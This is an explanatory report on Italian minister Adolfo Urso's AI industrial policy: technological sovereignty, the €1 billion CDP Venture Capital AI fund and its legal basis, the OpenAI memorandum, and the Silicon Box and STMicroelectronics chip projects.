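# Adolfo Urso on AI as industrial policy: sovereignty, investment and microelectronics

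## Who is Adolfo Urso, and what does he mean by technological sovereignty?

Adolfo Urso is an Italian politician who has headed the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy (MIMIT), the country's industry ministry, since October 2022. He is a senator for Fratelli d'Italia, the right-wing party of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Before joining her government, he chaired COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Urso treats artificial intelligence mainly as a matter of industrial policy. He wants Italy to depend less on foreign technology, finance its own AI companies and bring AI into its many small factories. Europeans usually discuss concerns about such dependence in terms of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's or region's ability to develop, make or control the technologies it depends on.

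### What his ministry controls

MIMIT runs many of the state's incentives for companies, including support for chip plants and for business spending on digital technology. But the economy ministry controls the money, and much of what Urso announces has to go through it. He described one such case in an interview published by il Giornale on 25 October, *Adolfo Urso* (2026). MIMIT had drafted a reform of the state fund that guarantees loans to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and the draft was with the economy ministry, which had to settle the changes to the law.

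The cabinet as a whole holds other powers, including the "golden power", which lets the government block foreign takeovers of strategic companies or set conditions on them. Urso counts its use to protect two refining companies among the government's successes. The cabinet also decides which large investments are of national strategic interest. By August 2026 it had given seven data-centre programmes that status, according to *L'Italia non ha ancora una strategia sui data center* (Bonato, 2026).

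The prime minister's office also has a strong claim to authority over data centre policy. Fabrizio Massaro reported in il Giornale's *Rivoluzione data center* (2026) that the office was working with MIMIT and the environment and university ministries on a single reform of the rules. The next day, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for digital transformation in the prime minister's office, explained in an interview, il Giornale's *Alessio Butti* (2026), how the national strategy would sort data centres into three classes. Urso is the government's most visible voice on AI and industry, but he often announces things that someone else must sign or pay for.

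### The plan he gave the Senate

On 14 May 2024 Urso laid out his AI policy before a Senate committee that was studying how digital technology could help Italy plan, build and monitor its roads, railways and ports. He spent almost no time on that subject. According to the verbatim record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 12* (2024), he presented "the industrial policy strategy" of his ministry, which he divided into three levels.

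For Urso, the base level was applied industrial research, which should produce ideas and patents. The second level was creating companies out of that research. He said Italy had long failed to get enough businesses out of its universities. The €1 billion that the government was steering towards AI was meant for this level, and would go through CDP Venture Capital, the venture capital manager of Italy's state-controlled lender, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. The top level was spreading AI among ordinary companies, especially SMEs, mainly through the Transizione 4.0 and 5.0 incentive plans. He argued that if small firms were left out, AI could widen the gaps inside economies that have a lot of them, such as Italy, Japan and Germany. He put the whole effort at €1.5 billion, including almost half a billion euros from other measures, some of them in Italy's EU-financed recovery plan.

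He then placed the work on a map, a "quadrilateral" of four cities:

- Genoa would do the basic research, at the Italian Institute of Technology, which is strong in robotics and has about €100 million a year. Urso expected it to devote a good part of that to AI.
- Bologna would supply the computing, through the university consortium CINECA and its supercomputer Leonardo. (He spoke of quantum computing there, although Leonardo is a conventional machine.)
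- Turin would apply the results to industry. The government had set up the foundation AI4I there a few days before, and Urso called the city the missing piece.
- Pavia would handle the hardware, through the chip-design foundation Chips-IT.

Turin's task was closest to the work of Urso's own ministry. He told the senators that a manufacturing country gains little from developing AI for its own sake and needs to apply it in particular sectors, and he listed cars, finance, pharmaceuticals, tourism and aerospace. If Italy failed to modernise them, he said, it would fall behind other countries technologically and could hardly catch up.

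The plan was partly a relabelling of what already existed. The institutes in Genoa and Bologna were years older than Urso's ministry in its present form, and he added a division of labour between them and the two new foundations. The legislation was less advanced than he made it sound. He said the government's AI bill was already before parliament, but the committee's chair told him there was still no trace of it. He also promised a second bill, on new enabling technologies, which he said would have to pass by the end of that year.

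The exchange at the end illustrates Urso's priorities. Lorenzo Basso, an opposition senator from Genoa, recalled the collapse of the city's Morandi bridge and asked what AI could do to make Italy's viaducts and tunnels safe. Urso replied by talking about chips, solar panels and wind turbines. He said Italy can and must become a country that produces digital and green technology. He ended by saying that Europe needed to reach strategic autonomy, the EU's term for being able to act without depending on outside powers for critical goods and technologies. He called AI "the first frontier" of this innovation.

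### What he means by sovereignty

Urso has not defined "sovereignty" precisely. Read in order, his statements describe an arrangement well short of self-sufficiency, in which Europe keeps control of its data and industrial know-how, Italy makes what its factories are suited to make, and friendly countries supply or finance much of the rest.

The data part goes back to a meeting in Rome on 30 October 2023 between Urso, Germany's Robert Habeck and France's Bruno Le Maire, whose title included "Industrial and Digital Sovereignty". The Embassy of Italy in Paris published their joint statement in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*. The ministers asked for protection of Europe's sensitive data and, for the most sensitive, protection against "extraterritorial legislations", laws that let one state demand data held in another. Europeans usually have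 the American CLOUD Act in mind. The ministers also wanted more European venture capital and simpler procedures for cross-border projects, and they backed a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The statement mentions "strategic sovereignty" once, in its closing line, alongside security and technological leadership. Urso himself made a milder call to work on AI at EU level "hand-in-hand with industry".

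He has since been careless about the details of this meeting. In the Senate he dated it to November 2023. In June 2026 he dated it to 2024, according to Radiocor's *AI* report of 19 June 2026. He may have been thinking of a later session of the same three ministers at Meudon, outside Paris, which the Embassy of Italy in Paris covers in *Missione del Ministro delle Imprese e del Made in Italy* (2024). He also said that the Rome meeting had pointed the European Commission towards writing the AI Act, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, and the ministers in Rome welcomed negotiations that were already under way.

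Urso came closest to defining technological sovereignty at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that investing in supercomputers means keeping "our data and our know-how" under European control, without depending on other global powers. He called data centres "the mines of the future". He said Europe had a duty to follow an autonomous path, with science serving people, and that rules would not be enough without tools to attract investment. Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025) links this to the "third way" between the United States and China, a phrase it credits to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Urso plainly agreed with the idea.

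In most of these remarks, Urso means European sovereignty. At a meeting of industry ministers in Berlin in autumn 2025, Prima Pagina News reported, he wanted Europe to move faster on AI and quantum technology and to stop putting off decisions about supply chain resilience, because "we have already lost too many years". Strategic autonomy was again on his agenda when he went to Brussels in January 2026, according to Prima Pagina News (2026). He has also offered the idea to countries outside Europe. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, MIMIT's AI Hub, an Italian initiative to spread AI in Africa, signed a non-binding agreement with an Indian foundation and Kenya's ministry for the digital economy. The Embassy of Italy in New Delhi (2026) presented the agreement as a first example of three-way cooperation on "data-sovereign AI", with voice systems in African languages as a priority.

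His ambition has narrowed over the three years. In Rome he supported European foundation models. In June 2026 he told a conference at his ministry that Europe is behind the United States and that the money for Italian start-ups was meant to help it catch up. By November he had more or less conceded generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Zazoom's *Urso* (2026), a summary of an interview with the daily La Verità, reports him saying that Italy has lost ground there but can still compete in physical AI, which controls robots and machines, and that it needs data centres to protect its own data. Physical AI is a reasonable choice for a country with a large machinery industry and few big software companies, but it means accepting that Italian firms will go on using other people's language models.

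### China as a rival, the United States as an ally

Urso worries about dependence on both powers, in very different tones.

Urso is blunt about China, and not only on AI. According to LaPresse's *Urso* report (2025), he told a business assembly in December 2025 that the EU, at Italy's prompting, would halve its steel import quotas and double tariffs on Chinese steel. He also cited a European plan to reduce dependence for critical raw materials. On 28 August 2026, according to Radiocor's *AI* report of the same day, he said that one of Europe's most important robotics companies was Italian and was working on humanoid robots, so that Italy could avoid being "invaded" by Chinese ones. He said such machines were already replacing human labour in China and that their makers meant to do the same elsewhere. He wanted Italy to build humanoids that serve Italian workers and protect the welfare state,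 and proposed talks with companies and trade unions.

Two weeks later, at a space summit in Paris, he went further, saying Italy has all the skills for a national humanoid project that "frees us in this case too from dependence on China" (Radiocor's *AI* report, 10 September 2026). Sovereignty here means that Italy, rather than Europe, makes the product itself. Genoa's record in robotics makes his claim about skills easier to believe than his claim about independence from China. He did not explain in Paris how Italy would produce humanoids in large numbers and at a price that competes with Chinese factories.

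Urso is careful about the United States. In February 2026, after a US Supreme Court ruling on tariffs, he told the daily La Stampa that America is Italy's main market outside Europe and its main political and military ally, according to a summary by LaPresse. He said Europe was working with other partners towards strategic autonomy, but that this would take time: "Today we are vulnerable, and we must act in coordination with the United States." He gave energy, critical raw materials, space and defence as examples of where Europe needs autonomy. He did not include AI, so the quotation is weak evidence that he was warning about American AI.

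His mission to Washington in 2026 fits the same pattern. *Space, AI and critical technologies*, an article on the news site Decode39, described his meetings with administration officials, private companies and NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, on space, critical minerals and emerging technologies. Decode39's interpretation is that Urso wants Italy to be part of the most advanced Western supply chains and to rely less on China. This agrees with a speech he gave at an event held by the energy company Enel in Rome. Blitz Quotidiano reported him saying that Europe needed its own policy to answer America's "assertive" one, so that Europe and America could meet China's "systemic" challenge together.

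This position came under strain in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic for people without US citizenship. The administration officially cited a flaw in a model's safeguards. The news site Formiche.net, in *Anthropic, la fine del tecno-laissez faire americano* (2026), called this a pretext and argued that Washington was punishing the company for resisting federal pressure. Whatever the motive, the restriction showed that an ally could cut Europeans off from a technology they could not match. Urso spoke about AI at his ministry on 19 June, about a week into the affair. Radiocor's report of the speech covers his remarks on Europe's lag and the start-up money but doesn't mention Anthropic, and a search found no reaction from him elsewhere.

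In all these warnings Urso names countries but not companies. He came closest to naming companies at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, where he supported binding rules for complex systems and, as Business24 reported, cautioned against concentrating "excessive power" in a few private organisations, which he did not identify. He welcomes foreign technology firms that bring investment. In July 2026 the cabinet backed €8 billion of data-centre projects, including seven sites near Milan for the American company Equinix. *Data center, dal Cdm ok a investimenti per 8 miliardi* (Federica Meta, 2026) reports that Urso responded by saying Italy was once again a credible destination for large international investment in technology. In the October interview with il Giornale he also reported good progress in talks with Azerbaijan on partnerships in AI, data centres and microelectronics.

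### The objections

Critics of technological sovereignty in Italy mostly share Urso's worry, but they dispute how much independence Europe can afford and what counts as independence.

Stefano da Empoli, who heads the think tank I-Com, wrote in the week after the Anthropic decision that Europe's indignation could make matters worse. In *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica* (da Empoli, 2026), he blames Europeans for their lack of technology giants. He argues that they relied on regulating other people's inventions and kept a fragmented single market, whose paperwork, multiplied by 27 member states, weighs most on small and new companies. Even if these obstacles vanished overnight, Europe would need years to grow rivals to the American and Chinese firms.

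For now, he accepts replacing non-European suppliers in a few sensitive uses, such as French intelligence's move from the American company Palantir to the French firm ChapsVision. By his figures, ChapsVision has revenue of €200 million, while Palantir has $4.5 billion and spends nearly $600 million a year on research and development. If that swap were repeated across the economy, European businesses, over 90% of them SMEs, could end up with worse products at higher prices. They might also be easier to hack, because their new suppliers would have less to spend on security. Urso's remarks in Paris about rules and in Berlin about lost years are consistent with the diagnosis. The point about prices is harder for Urso, since the small manufacturers he wants to adopt AI are the customers who would pay them.

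Franco Bernabè, a former head of the energy group Eni and of Telecom Italia, edited *Dal modello alla fabbrica* (Bernabè, Zizza and colleagues, 2026). He chairs TechVisory, the consultancy that co-published the study, so he has a business interest in companies taking the subject seriously. He writes that no European economy has the money or the industry to compete alone with the United States and China in every part of the AI chain, and that trying would waste scarce resources. He redefines sovereignty as the capacity to choose. A sovereign company or state can decide which dependencies to accept, check where its data are and who can see them, and replace a supplier when prices or politics require it. By this definition, it can rely heavily on American models and still be sovereign, as long as it keeps its most valuable data on systems it controls and another supplier is available.

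Urso's ministry has given nearly the same answer. In July 2026 one of its officials, Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi, described the Italian line as interoperability, data protection and freedom of choice, and rejected isolationism. Adnkronos' headline summarized this as "sovereignty without autarky" (*Sovranità senza autarchia*, 2026). These are an official's words, not Urso's, but Urso's efforts to attract foreign investors and his November remarks on generative AI suggest he takes a similar view. Bernabè also thinks Italy neither can nor needs to build the largest general models, and should combine AI with its manufacturing expertise.

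Urso argues that Italy needs data centres to keep its data safe, but Bernabè and colleagues argue that a data centre on Italian soil is not automatically sovereign. If a company under foreign jurisdiction owns it, writes its management software, supplies its security updates or holds the encryption keys, foreign law may still reach the data inside. Urso endorsed that same concern in Rome in 2023. By this test, the Equinix sites bring Italy investment and computing capacity, but whether they bring control depends on contracts, keys and software that Urso doesn't address in his public case for data centres. Bernabè and colleagues also find that responsibility for digital sovereignty in Italy is scattered among several administrations, and that no central body has the tools and money to turn decisions into action. The shared data-centre reform supports this finding, and no industry minister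 can solve the problem alone.

Mila Fiordalisi's *Su digitale e tecnologie l'Europa continua a pagare il "pizzo"* (Domani, 2026) covers a Chamber of Deputies dossier on the Commission's technological sovereignty package. (*Pizzo* is mafia protection money.) She reported that Europe's dependence on American cloud services will grow between now and 2028. She also called sovereignty a Brussels slogan. That verdict is her own, and Domani is critical of the government, but the forecast is damaging without it. It also bears on Urso's own plans. In October 2026 he told il Giornale that the next budget would encourage companies to buy software, including through the cloud, and help SMEs bring AI into production. He did not say which cloud providers would qualify. Unless the incentive favours European suppliers, some of that public money will go to the American providers on which Europe already depends.

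## What is the €1 billion AI fund, and where has the money gone?

Urso's plan for turning research into companies depends on €1 billion of public venture capital. The AI fund itself has €500 million and the rest is to come through other funds, though people usually call the whole sum a €1 billion AI fund. The state had set the money aside for venture capital before anyone announced that it would go to AI.

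### One billion, several announcements

Giorgia Meloni announced the fund on 12 March 2024 in a video message to an AI conference in Rome. The Cyprus Mail reported that it would start with €1 billion. Agostino Scornajenchi, then chief executive of CDP Venture Capital, told the conference that the fund could raise another €2 billion from the private sector.

On 8 April CDP Venture Capital (2024) presented its business plan for 2024–2028, with €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity together:

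- €580 million for start-ups that apply the technology in particular sectors.
- €300 million for mature companies that are ready to expand abroad and might become "national champions".
- €120 million for technology transfer, which Reuters described as mainly for university research projects.

Spread evenly over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year. Italian start-ups raised a little over €630 million in the first half of 2025, according to CDP Venture Capital's *Italy VC Monitor*. If the second half was similar, €200 million would be about a sixth of the year's total. That is a lot for Italy but very little compared with what the leading American AI companies spend.

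The expected private money shrank quickly. The April plan aimed for €8 billion under management by 2028 across all sectors, including €1 billion from outside investors. That €1 billion is half of what Scornajenchi had suggested for AI alone less than four weeks earlier. He may have been counting private money that would go straight into the start-ups, which would not count as under CDP Venture Capital's management. Emanuele Levi replaced him at the end of May 2025, according to CDP Venture Capital. In November 2026 the state lender was still working on how to bring in private investors. Il Giornale's *Cdp e Confindustria insieme per rafforzare le start up* (2026) reports its two-year agreement with the employers' federation, Confindustria, to attract capital from funds, pension schemes and banks.

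On 14 May 2024, Urso told the Senate that the government's AI bill directed "over a billion" of CDP Venture Capital's resources to AI, which he called initial funding. He said other measures brought the total to €1.5 billion, but did not list them. Shortly afterwards, according to the Senato della Repubblica's verbatim record, he said that the bill itself directed the whole €1.5 billion, although it capped these investments at €1 billion. Some of the unlisted measures came from the recovery plan, which was also a source of CDP Venture Capital's money, so Urso may have counted some of it twice.

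By October 2024 the €1 billion had a different structure. CDP Venture Capital (2024) described a €500 million Artificial Intelligence Fund, headed by Vincenzo Di Nicola, that would invest in AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology. The other €500 million would come from co-investment in AI applications alongside the firm's other lines of business, which include manufacturing, life sciences, energy, space and food.

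The April and October versions are compatible, since April's sorts the money by type of company and October's by the fund that pays. But the October version makes the €1 billion much harder to count. For example, if the fund for food companies bought a stake in a firm that uses AI to sort fruit, CDP Venture Capital could count the purchase towards the AI total even if it would have bought the stake anyway.

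### How such a fund invests

CDP Venture Capital is an asset manager. CDP Equity, part of the state lender's group, owns 70% of it, and Invitalia, the state agency for large industrial investments, owns 30%. CDP Venture Capital's funds mostly buy shares in companies, either directly or through other venture capital funds.

Suppose a fund pays €2 million for new shares in a start-up that both sides value at €8 million beforehand. The company is now worth €10 million and the fund owns a fifth of it. If a buyer later pays €50 million for the company, the fund receives €10 million, unless later investors have diluted its share. If the company fails, the fund will probably lose its €2 million. If the state gave the company a €2 million grant instead, the founders would keep all their shares and the state would have no claim on the profits.

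The AI law also allows "quasi-equity", a term for instruments between a loan and a share. A typical example is a loan that the lender can later convert into shares.

In its brochure, CDP Venture Capital (2025) says it works "according to the market", meaning that it wants a return as well as stronger Italian companies. A ministry can pay out a grant budget as soon as enough companies qualify, but a fund that seeks a return should hold on to its money until it finds companies worth backing. The €1 billion set aside in 2024 could therefore still be mostly unspent years later, and this would not be proof of failure.

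Investing on market terms also limits which companies the fund can help. A small manufacturer that wants to use AI on its production line is not a candidate unless it is also developing something new with strong growth prospects. Urso relies on tax incentives to reach manufacturers that only want to use AI.

### What article 23 authorises

The Senate passed Italy's AI law by 77 votes to 55 on 17 September 2025, giving the €1 billion its legal basis. The AI Fund was almost a year old by then. Article 23 of the law (Law 132 of 2025), published in Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), authorises equity and quasi-equity investment of up to €1 billion in total. The article sets no minimum and no deadline.

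Innovative SMEs with high growth potential can receive the money at any stage from first experiments to expansion. Larger companies can also receive it if the aim is to turn them into national technology champions. Besides AI, the eligible fields include cybersecurity, quantum technology, telecommunications (5G in particular), edge computing, open software architectures, signal processing and Web3, a label for internet services built on blockchains. The article reserves no share for AI, so the state could in principle invest a large part of the "AI billion" in telecoms and cybersecurity.

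Parliament loosened the requirement that companies be based in Italy. The original bill required both their registered office and their operations to be there, according to a 2024 analysis by the Italian Senate's budget office. The final law requires only an operating base, so a company registered in the United States could qualify through an Italian operation. The change may help founders who register abroad in order to reach foreign investors, but it weakens the link between public money and Italian control.

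Article 23 of the law draws the money from the Venture Capital Support Fund, which parliament created in the budget law for 2019. Much of the fund's money predates Urso's tenure. His ministry, then called MISE, had put in €2 billion under the Infrastructure Decree of 2021, and the recovery plan was to add €550 million, according to AteneoWeb. The government told the Senate's budget office that the ministry had already committed all of the fund's resources and transferred them to CDP Venture Capital. The related treasury account held €1.77 billion in cash. The budget office raised no objection. But the account served the whole venture capital programme, so €1 billion for AI would have taken more than half of the cash then available for all sectors.

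MIMIT is the investor, but it shares control of the money with the prime minister's digital department and the national cybersecurity agency, which also have representatives on the funds' governing bodies.

The final law does not define "co-investment by other funds", the channel through which half of the billion is supposed to flow. An opinion that the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house, printed with the bill had suggested clarifying what the phrase meant and whether it referred to a mix of new and existing funds. The consolidated law as of 30 April 2026, which Cesvot has published, shows no change to these provisions.

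### The complaint that there is no new money

The Democratic Party, the main opposition party, voted against the bill in the lower house in June 2025. Its deputies complained in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025) that the bill was underfunded and essentially cost-neutral, while France had made €100 billion available. They also criticised the lack of investment in training.

They were right that the bill added no money for companies. Analysts at the Camera dei Deputati pointed to article 27, which rules out new costs to the public finances. The law does give the foreign ministry €300,000 a year for AI trials in 2025 and 2026, but that money comes from an existing reserve. The comparison with France is much weaker. Most of the French total was private investment pledges, largely for data centres, while Italy's billion is public money for buying stakes in companies.

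Undersecretary Alessio Butti gave the government's reply when Alessia Cruciani interviewed him for *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (2025). He said the investment was possible "first of all thanks to CDP". He argued that it made sense to assess projects from business and research case by case because the money was public. He added that his department would have an important role in deciding how to direct and increase the billion. The priorities he named were high-quality datasets that developers can legally use and the combination of AI with robotics.

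Butti's defence of case-by-case investment is sound, but it does not address whether the funding is new. He did not claim that the law created new funding, and he did not say where an increase would come from. The government reserved part of an existing pool for a group of technologies. That can still be useful, since it gives the manager a mandate and helps start-ups know where to apply, but other sectors may get less.

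Italian law authorised the €1 billion, and the money comes from Italy's venture capital pool. *Italia*, CDP Venture Capital's paper on its AI strategy, wrongly credits the EU's AI Act with allocating it. The Act regulates AI systems and gave the Italian fund no money.

### How much has reached companies?

In June 2026, in the speech at his ministry about Europe's lag behind the United States, Urso said that the government had allocated over a billion euros. "Allocated" is fair if it means that the ministry has reserved the money and handed it to a manager. But the law caps these investments at €1 billion, so "over" is harder to justify unless he was again including other measures.

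Money from that allocation reaches a company in three steps. The ministry commits money to CDP Venture Capital, which commits part of it to a fund or programme. The fund or programme then chooses a company, agrees a price and pays for the shares, and only this last step is an investment. In 2024, the government reported that the first step was complete for the Venture Capital Support Fund as a whole.

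The AI strategy paper, written after parliament had passed the AI law, still describes the rest as future spending, saying the "newly established" fund will deploy €500 million. CDP Venture Capital wants to fund chips designed for AI and possible alternatives to the graphics processors that now dominate AI computing. It prefers small language models adapted to Italian industries to large general ones, and it is interested in industrial and humanoid robots. These choices fit Urso's later emphasis on physical AI. But the paper gives no total for the money invested and names no company in the fund's portfolio, so it can't be used to check his claims.

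In September 2026, CDP Venture Capital and the private firm Scientifica Venture Capital launched SophIA, a national centre for turning AI and cybersecurity research into companies. Teleborsa's *CDP Venture Capital* gives its initial budget as €27.5 million, from the AI Fund and a separate technology transfer fund. SophIA is to support more than 20 ventures over three years, from proof of concept to early funding. The University of Naples Federico II is among its scientific backers.

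SophIA serves the goal Urso described to the Senate of getting more companies out of universities. Its budget is small, at under 3% of the €1 billion, and would give twenty ventures less than €1.4 million each on average. The money is a commitment that becomes investment only as SophIA picks its projects.

CDP Venture Capital has probably invested far more in AI than that. It took part directly in almost a quarter of all Italian venture capital deals in the first half of 2025, according to its market monitor, though that figure covers every sector. If the fund invested at an even pace under the April 2024 plan, it would put €600 million into companies by the end of 2026. Venture funds rarely spend evenly, so a lower total would not by itself mean that the plan had failed. But Urso's "over a billion" does not show how close the fund has come to the €600 million. To show that, CDP Venture Capital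 would have to publish a running total that separates the AI Fund's own investments from co-investments by its other funds.

### The memorandum with OpenAI

On 2 October 2024, CDP Venture Capital signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, after Meloni met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New York. Scornajenchi and OpenAI's Brad Lightcap commented in the announcement, but Urso did not.

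Under the memorandum, promising Italian start-ups would get access to OpenAI's technology, API credits (prepaid use of its models through a software connection), technical advice and introductions to American investors. The two sides would also develop courses with a group of universities and work with established companies to bring AI into their operations.

The investment part is vaguer than some coverage suggested. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Italian state lender CDP team up for AI use in startups* that OpenAI "would invest" in start-ups through CDP's venture capital arm. The Italian announcement uses the words *potrà investire* ("may invest") and gives no amount for either the investment or the credits.

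Whether the agreement fits a policy of reducing dependence depends on how the start-ups use the help. Scornajenchi defended it as a way to import the best international practice. A young company can test a product on a leading model for little money, and no Italian supplier offered an equivalent. But free credits are also a way to win customers. A start-up that builds its product around OpenAI's models will have to pay for them once the credits run out, possibly with money from the state's investment. A company can manage a change of supplier if it plans for one from the start, but switching gets harder as its product comes to rely on one model's behaviour. Besides the price, start-ups face the risk of American restrictions like those placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

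In its strategy paper, CDP Venture Capital says it wants Italy to create its own technology rather than just use foreign technology. The memorandum supports that aim where it helps founders develop something original, but works against it where it mainly spreads OpenAI's products among Italian companies. The agreement passes Franco Bernabè's test of sovereignty as long as the start-ups can leave.

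Later agreements gave start-ups somewhat more choice. In October 2025 CDP Venture Capital (2025) announced a similar memorandum with Google Cloud, which gives start-ups a second American source of technology and advice. In June 2026 it signed one with Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Radiocor's *Cdp Venture Capital* reports that the two plan to invest together in young companies working on AI, cybersecurity, semiconductors and other advanced technologies, and to invest in each other's national venture capital funds. The French agreement is closer to what Urso means by European sovereignty, but it offers capital and contacts, so start-ups will still need to get AI models elsewhere.

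## What has he backed in chips and computing, and how far has it got?

The state has set aside far more money for chips than for AI start-ups, with about €4 billion to attract chip plants and €1 billion for venture capital. Most of Urso's announcements concern two projects. Silicon Box, a Singaporean company, wants to assemble chips in Novara, west of Milan. STMicroelectronics (ST), a French-Italian chipmaker in which both states own shares, is expanding in Catania, in Sicily. At the start of December 2026, construction had not begun in Novara, and ST had only just reached a deal with its unions. Neither plant would make AI processors, though the Novara plant might assemble some.

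### The claim and the money behind it

In April 2024 Urso told reporters that Italy was "preparing to become one of the largest microelectronics producers in Europe". *Italy is preparing to become one of the largest microelectronics producers* (Ramos Alfaro, 2024) reported that the government planned to invest about €10 billion in the industry that year. Urso has since repeated the claim in various forms. In October 2026 he claimed more narrowly that Catania would be the most significant microelectronics site in "Mediterranean Europe", which excludes Germany.

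His ministry explained its strategy in a 2024 fact sheet, *Nota sulla microelettronica*. Italy would build on its existing strength in power electronics (chips that control electric current) and try to acquire a new one in "advanced backend", the assembly and testing of chips. Catania serves the first aim and Novara the second. The fact sheet lists the money:

- About €4 billion to attract large plants. ST and Silicon Box were the first two to benefit.
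- €1.8 billion of state support for Italian companies and research centres in two joint European projects on microelectronics.
- €225 million for Chips-IT in Pavia, to do advanced research with industry.
- A €360 million European pilot line, where researchers try out chips made of new materials. More than €200 million of that is for Catania.

Urso's best-known figure is his total for the year's investments in Italian microelectronics, which the news agency AGI reported in June 2024 as more than €9 billion. Silicon Box accounted for €3.2 billion and ST for €5 billion, so smaller foreign projects must have accounted for at least €800 million. The ministry named two, a project in Turin on which the German company Aixtron was spending up to €50 million and a design centre that the French company SiPearl was opening in Bologna, for which it gave no amount. In December 2024, in Il Sole 24 Ore's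 *Chip, EU OK for 1.3 billion aid for Silicon Box plant*, Urso said that investment had passed €9 billion "in 2024 alone" and put Italy second in Europe after Germany. But he was counting what companies had announced, including spending planned for the 2030s.

The government had also tried and failed to attract Intel, the American chipmaker, before Urso announced Silicon Box in March 2024. The fact sheet still lists Intel, alongside Sony, Infineon and ST, among the companies interested in working with Chips-IT, which would be a much smaller commitment for Intel than a factory.

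### Silicon Box in Novara

A chip factory prints circuits on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into small rectangles called dies. A bare die is fragile and cannot connect to a circuit board, so a second plant mounts it in a protective package with electrical contacts and tests it. Advanced packaging puts several small dies, or chiplets, into one package, where they behave like a single chip. One chiplet might do the calculations while another handles the connections.

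According to Online News' *Lo stabilimento di semiconduttori di Silicon Box a Novara entra nella fase* (2026), the Novara plant will be able to combine chiplets of different sizes from different manufacturers. It will use large panels instead of wafers, which allows higher output at lower cost, as the European Commission's *Open EU Foundry status granted to innovative chiplet facility* (2026) explains. Urso calls Novara Europe's first plant for producing chiplets, though more precisely it will join and test chiplets made in other factories.

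The project has moved slowly:

- **March 2024:** Urso announced the €3.2 billion investment.
- **June 2024:** Silicon Box chose Novara. It planned to start building in mid-2025 and begin production in 2028, according to Evertiq's *Silicon Box selects Piedmont for €3.2B Italian chip foundry*.
- **December 2024:** The European Commission gave state aid approval for €1.3 billion of Italian support.
- **March 2026:** Urso, Invitalia and Silicon Box signed the development agreement, which set the procedure for Invitalia's assessment. The Commission also granted the plant "Open EU Foundry" status under the European Chips Act. This brings administrative help, faster building permits and priority access to EU pilot lines.
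- **1 October 2026:** Invitalia's board approved the €1.3 billion, which comes from the national chip fund, as Radiocor's *Invitalia* reported.
- **9 November 2026:** Urso and local leaders presented the project in Novara, with a "virtual" laying of the first stone.

A week after the ceremony, the engineering firms Stantec and Drees & Sommer announced that the plant was entering "Basic Design", a more advanced stage of planning. Radiocor's *Invitalia* lists several steps that remained after Invitalia's vote, including a formal funding decision, due by the end of the year, and a single permit from Novara's mayor, Alessandro Canelli, who is also the government's special commissioner for the project. The vote therefore doesn't show that Silicon Box has received any of the money.

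In October, MIMIT was aiming for work to start in spring 2027. Teleborsa's *Microchip* (2026), reporting on the November presentation, gives the first months of 2027. On either date, construction will start at least a year and a half late. Most of the delay came after the European Commission had approved the aid. Italy and the company took another 15 months to sign the development agreement, and Invitalia took six more to finish its assessment.

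The recent announcements give no new date for first production. If building takes as long as Silicon Box originally expected, production would start around 2030. When the Commission approved the aid, it expected the plant to reach full capacity in 2033, and it gave the same year in March 2026. A 2030 start would therefore leave less time to increase output. Piedmont has set aside €9 million for infrastructure around the site. Novara has until the end of 2028 to complete those works, according to Radiocor's *Piemonte*.

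The aid would cover about 41% of the investment. Silicon Box promises 1,600 direct jobs, so the state would pay roughly €810,000 for each. The actual cost per job would be somewhat lower, because suppliers will also hire and construction should temporarily employ about 1,000 people. Chip plants need very expensive machines and fairly few workers, so a government that mainly wanted jobs would subsidise something else. The better justification is that the plant would add industrial capacity Europe lacks, though the strength of that case depends on what the plant ends up packaging.

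### STMicroelectronics in Catania

The Catania project is for silicon carbide chips, which switch and convert electricity rather than process data. They tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than ordinary silicon chips and waste less energy. This makes them useful in electric cars, where they help convert the battery's direct current into the alternating current the motor needs.

ST announced the plant in May 2024 at a cost of €5 billion, with about €2 billion of state aid and 2,000 jobs. The aid equals 40% of the investment, or €1 million a job. The region of Sicily has allocated €300 million from an EU-backed programme, according to Radiocor's *Sicilia*, though it is unclear whether this comes on top of the national aid.

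In June 2024 the ministry said the investment "has created" 2,000 skilled jobs, but most of them did not yet exist two and a half years later. LiveSicilia's *Stm, accordo al Mimit* (2026) puts the Catania workforce at about 5,000 and reports that ST plans to hire 2,000 to 2,500 more.

In between, however, ST announced about 1,500 redundancies in Italy, then withdrew them after the unions protested. The ministry then hosted ongoing talks between the company, the unions and local authorities. The greatest fear was for ST's plant at Agrate Brianza, near Milan, where more modern and automated lines need fewer people in some departments.

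In June 2026, Carlino (2026) reported in *Bruxelles spinge sui chip europei, ma a Catania manca l'acqua per produrli* that the new plant in Catania had stalled because it lacked a water supply. Chipmakers wash wafers continually in extremely pure water, and Sicily has suffered from drought for years. Barbagallo, a Democratic Party politician, called on Urso to intervene.

On 24 October 2026 Urso promised in Catania that everything about ST would be "defined and clear" by the end of the year (Radiocor's *St*). He more or less kept his word. On 30 November the company, the unions and the public authorities signed a framework agreement at his ministry for €9.7 billion of investment by 2034, €5.1 billion of it for Catania and the rest for Agrate. ST will keep at least the roughly 12,000 jobs it had in Italy in January 2025, and any departures will be voluntary. The city and the region said they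 could supply up to 800 cubic metres of water an hour. The workers still had to approve the deal in a referendum (Ullo 2026, *Svolta per la STMicroelectronics, firmato l'accordo quadro al Mimit*).

The agreement also indicates how little ST had spent in Catania. il Giornale's *StM, Italia al centro. Piano da 10 miliardi* (2026) puts the full programme there at €5.8 billion, of which ST had invested €700 million between 2021 and 2026. Urso had included €5 billion for Catania in his 2024 total.

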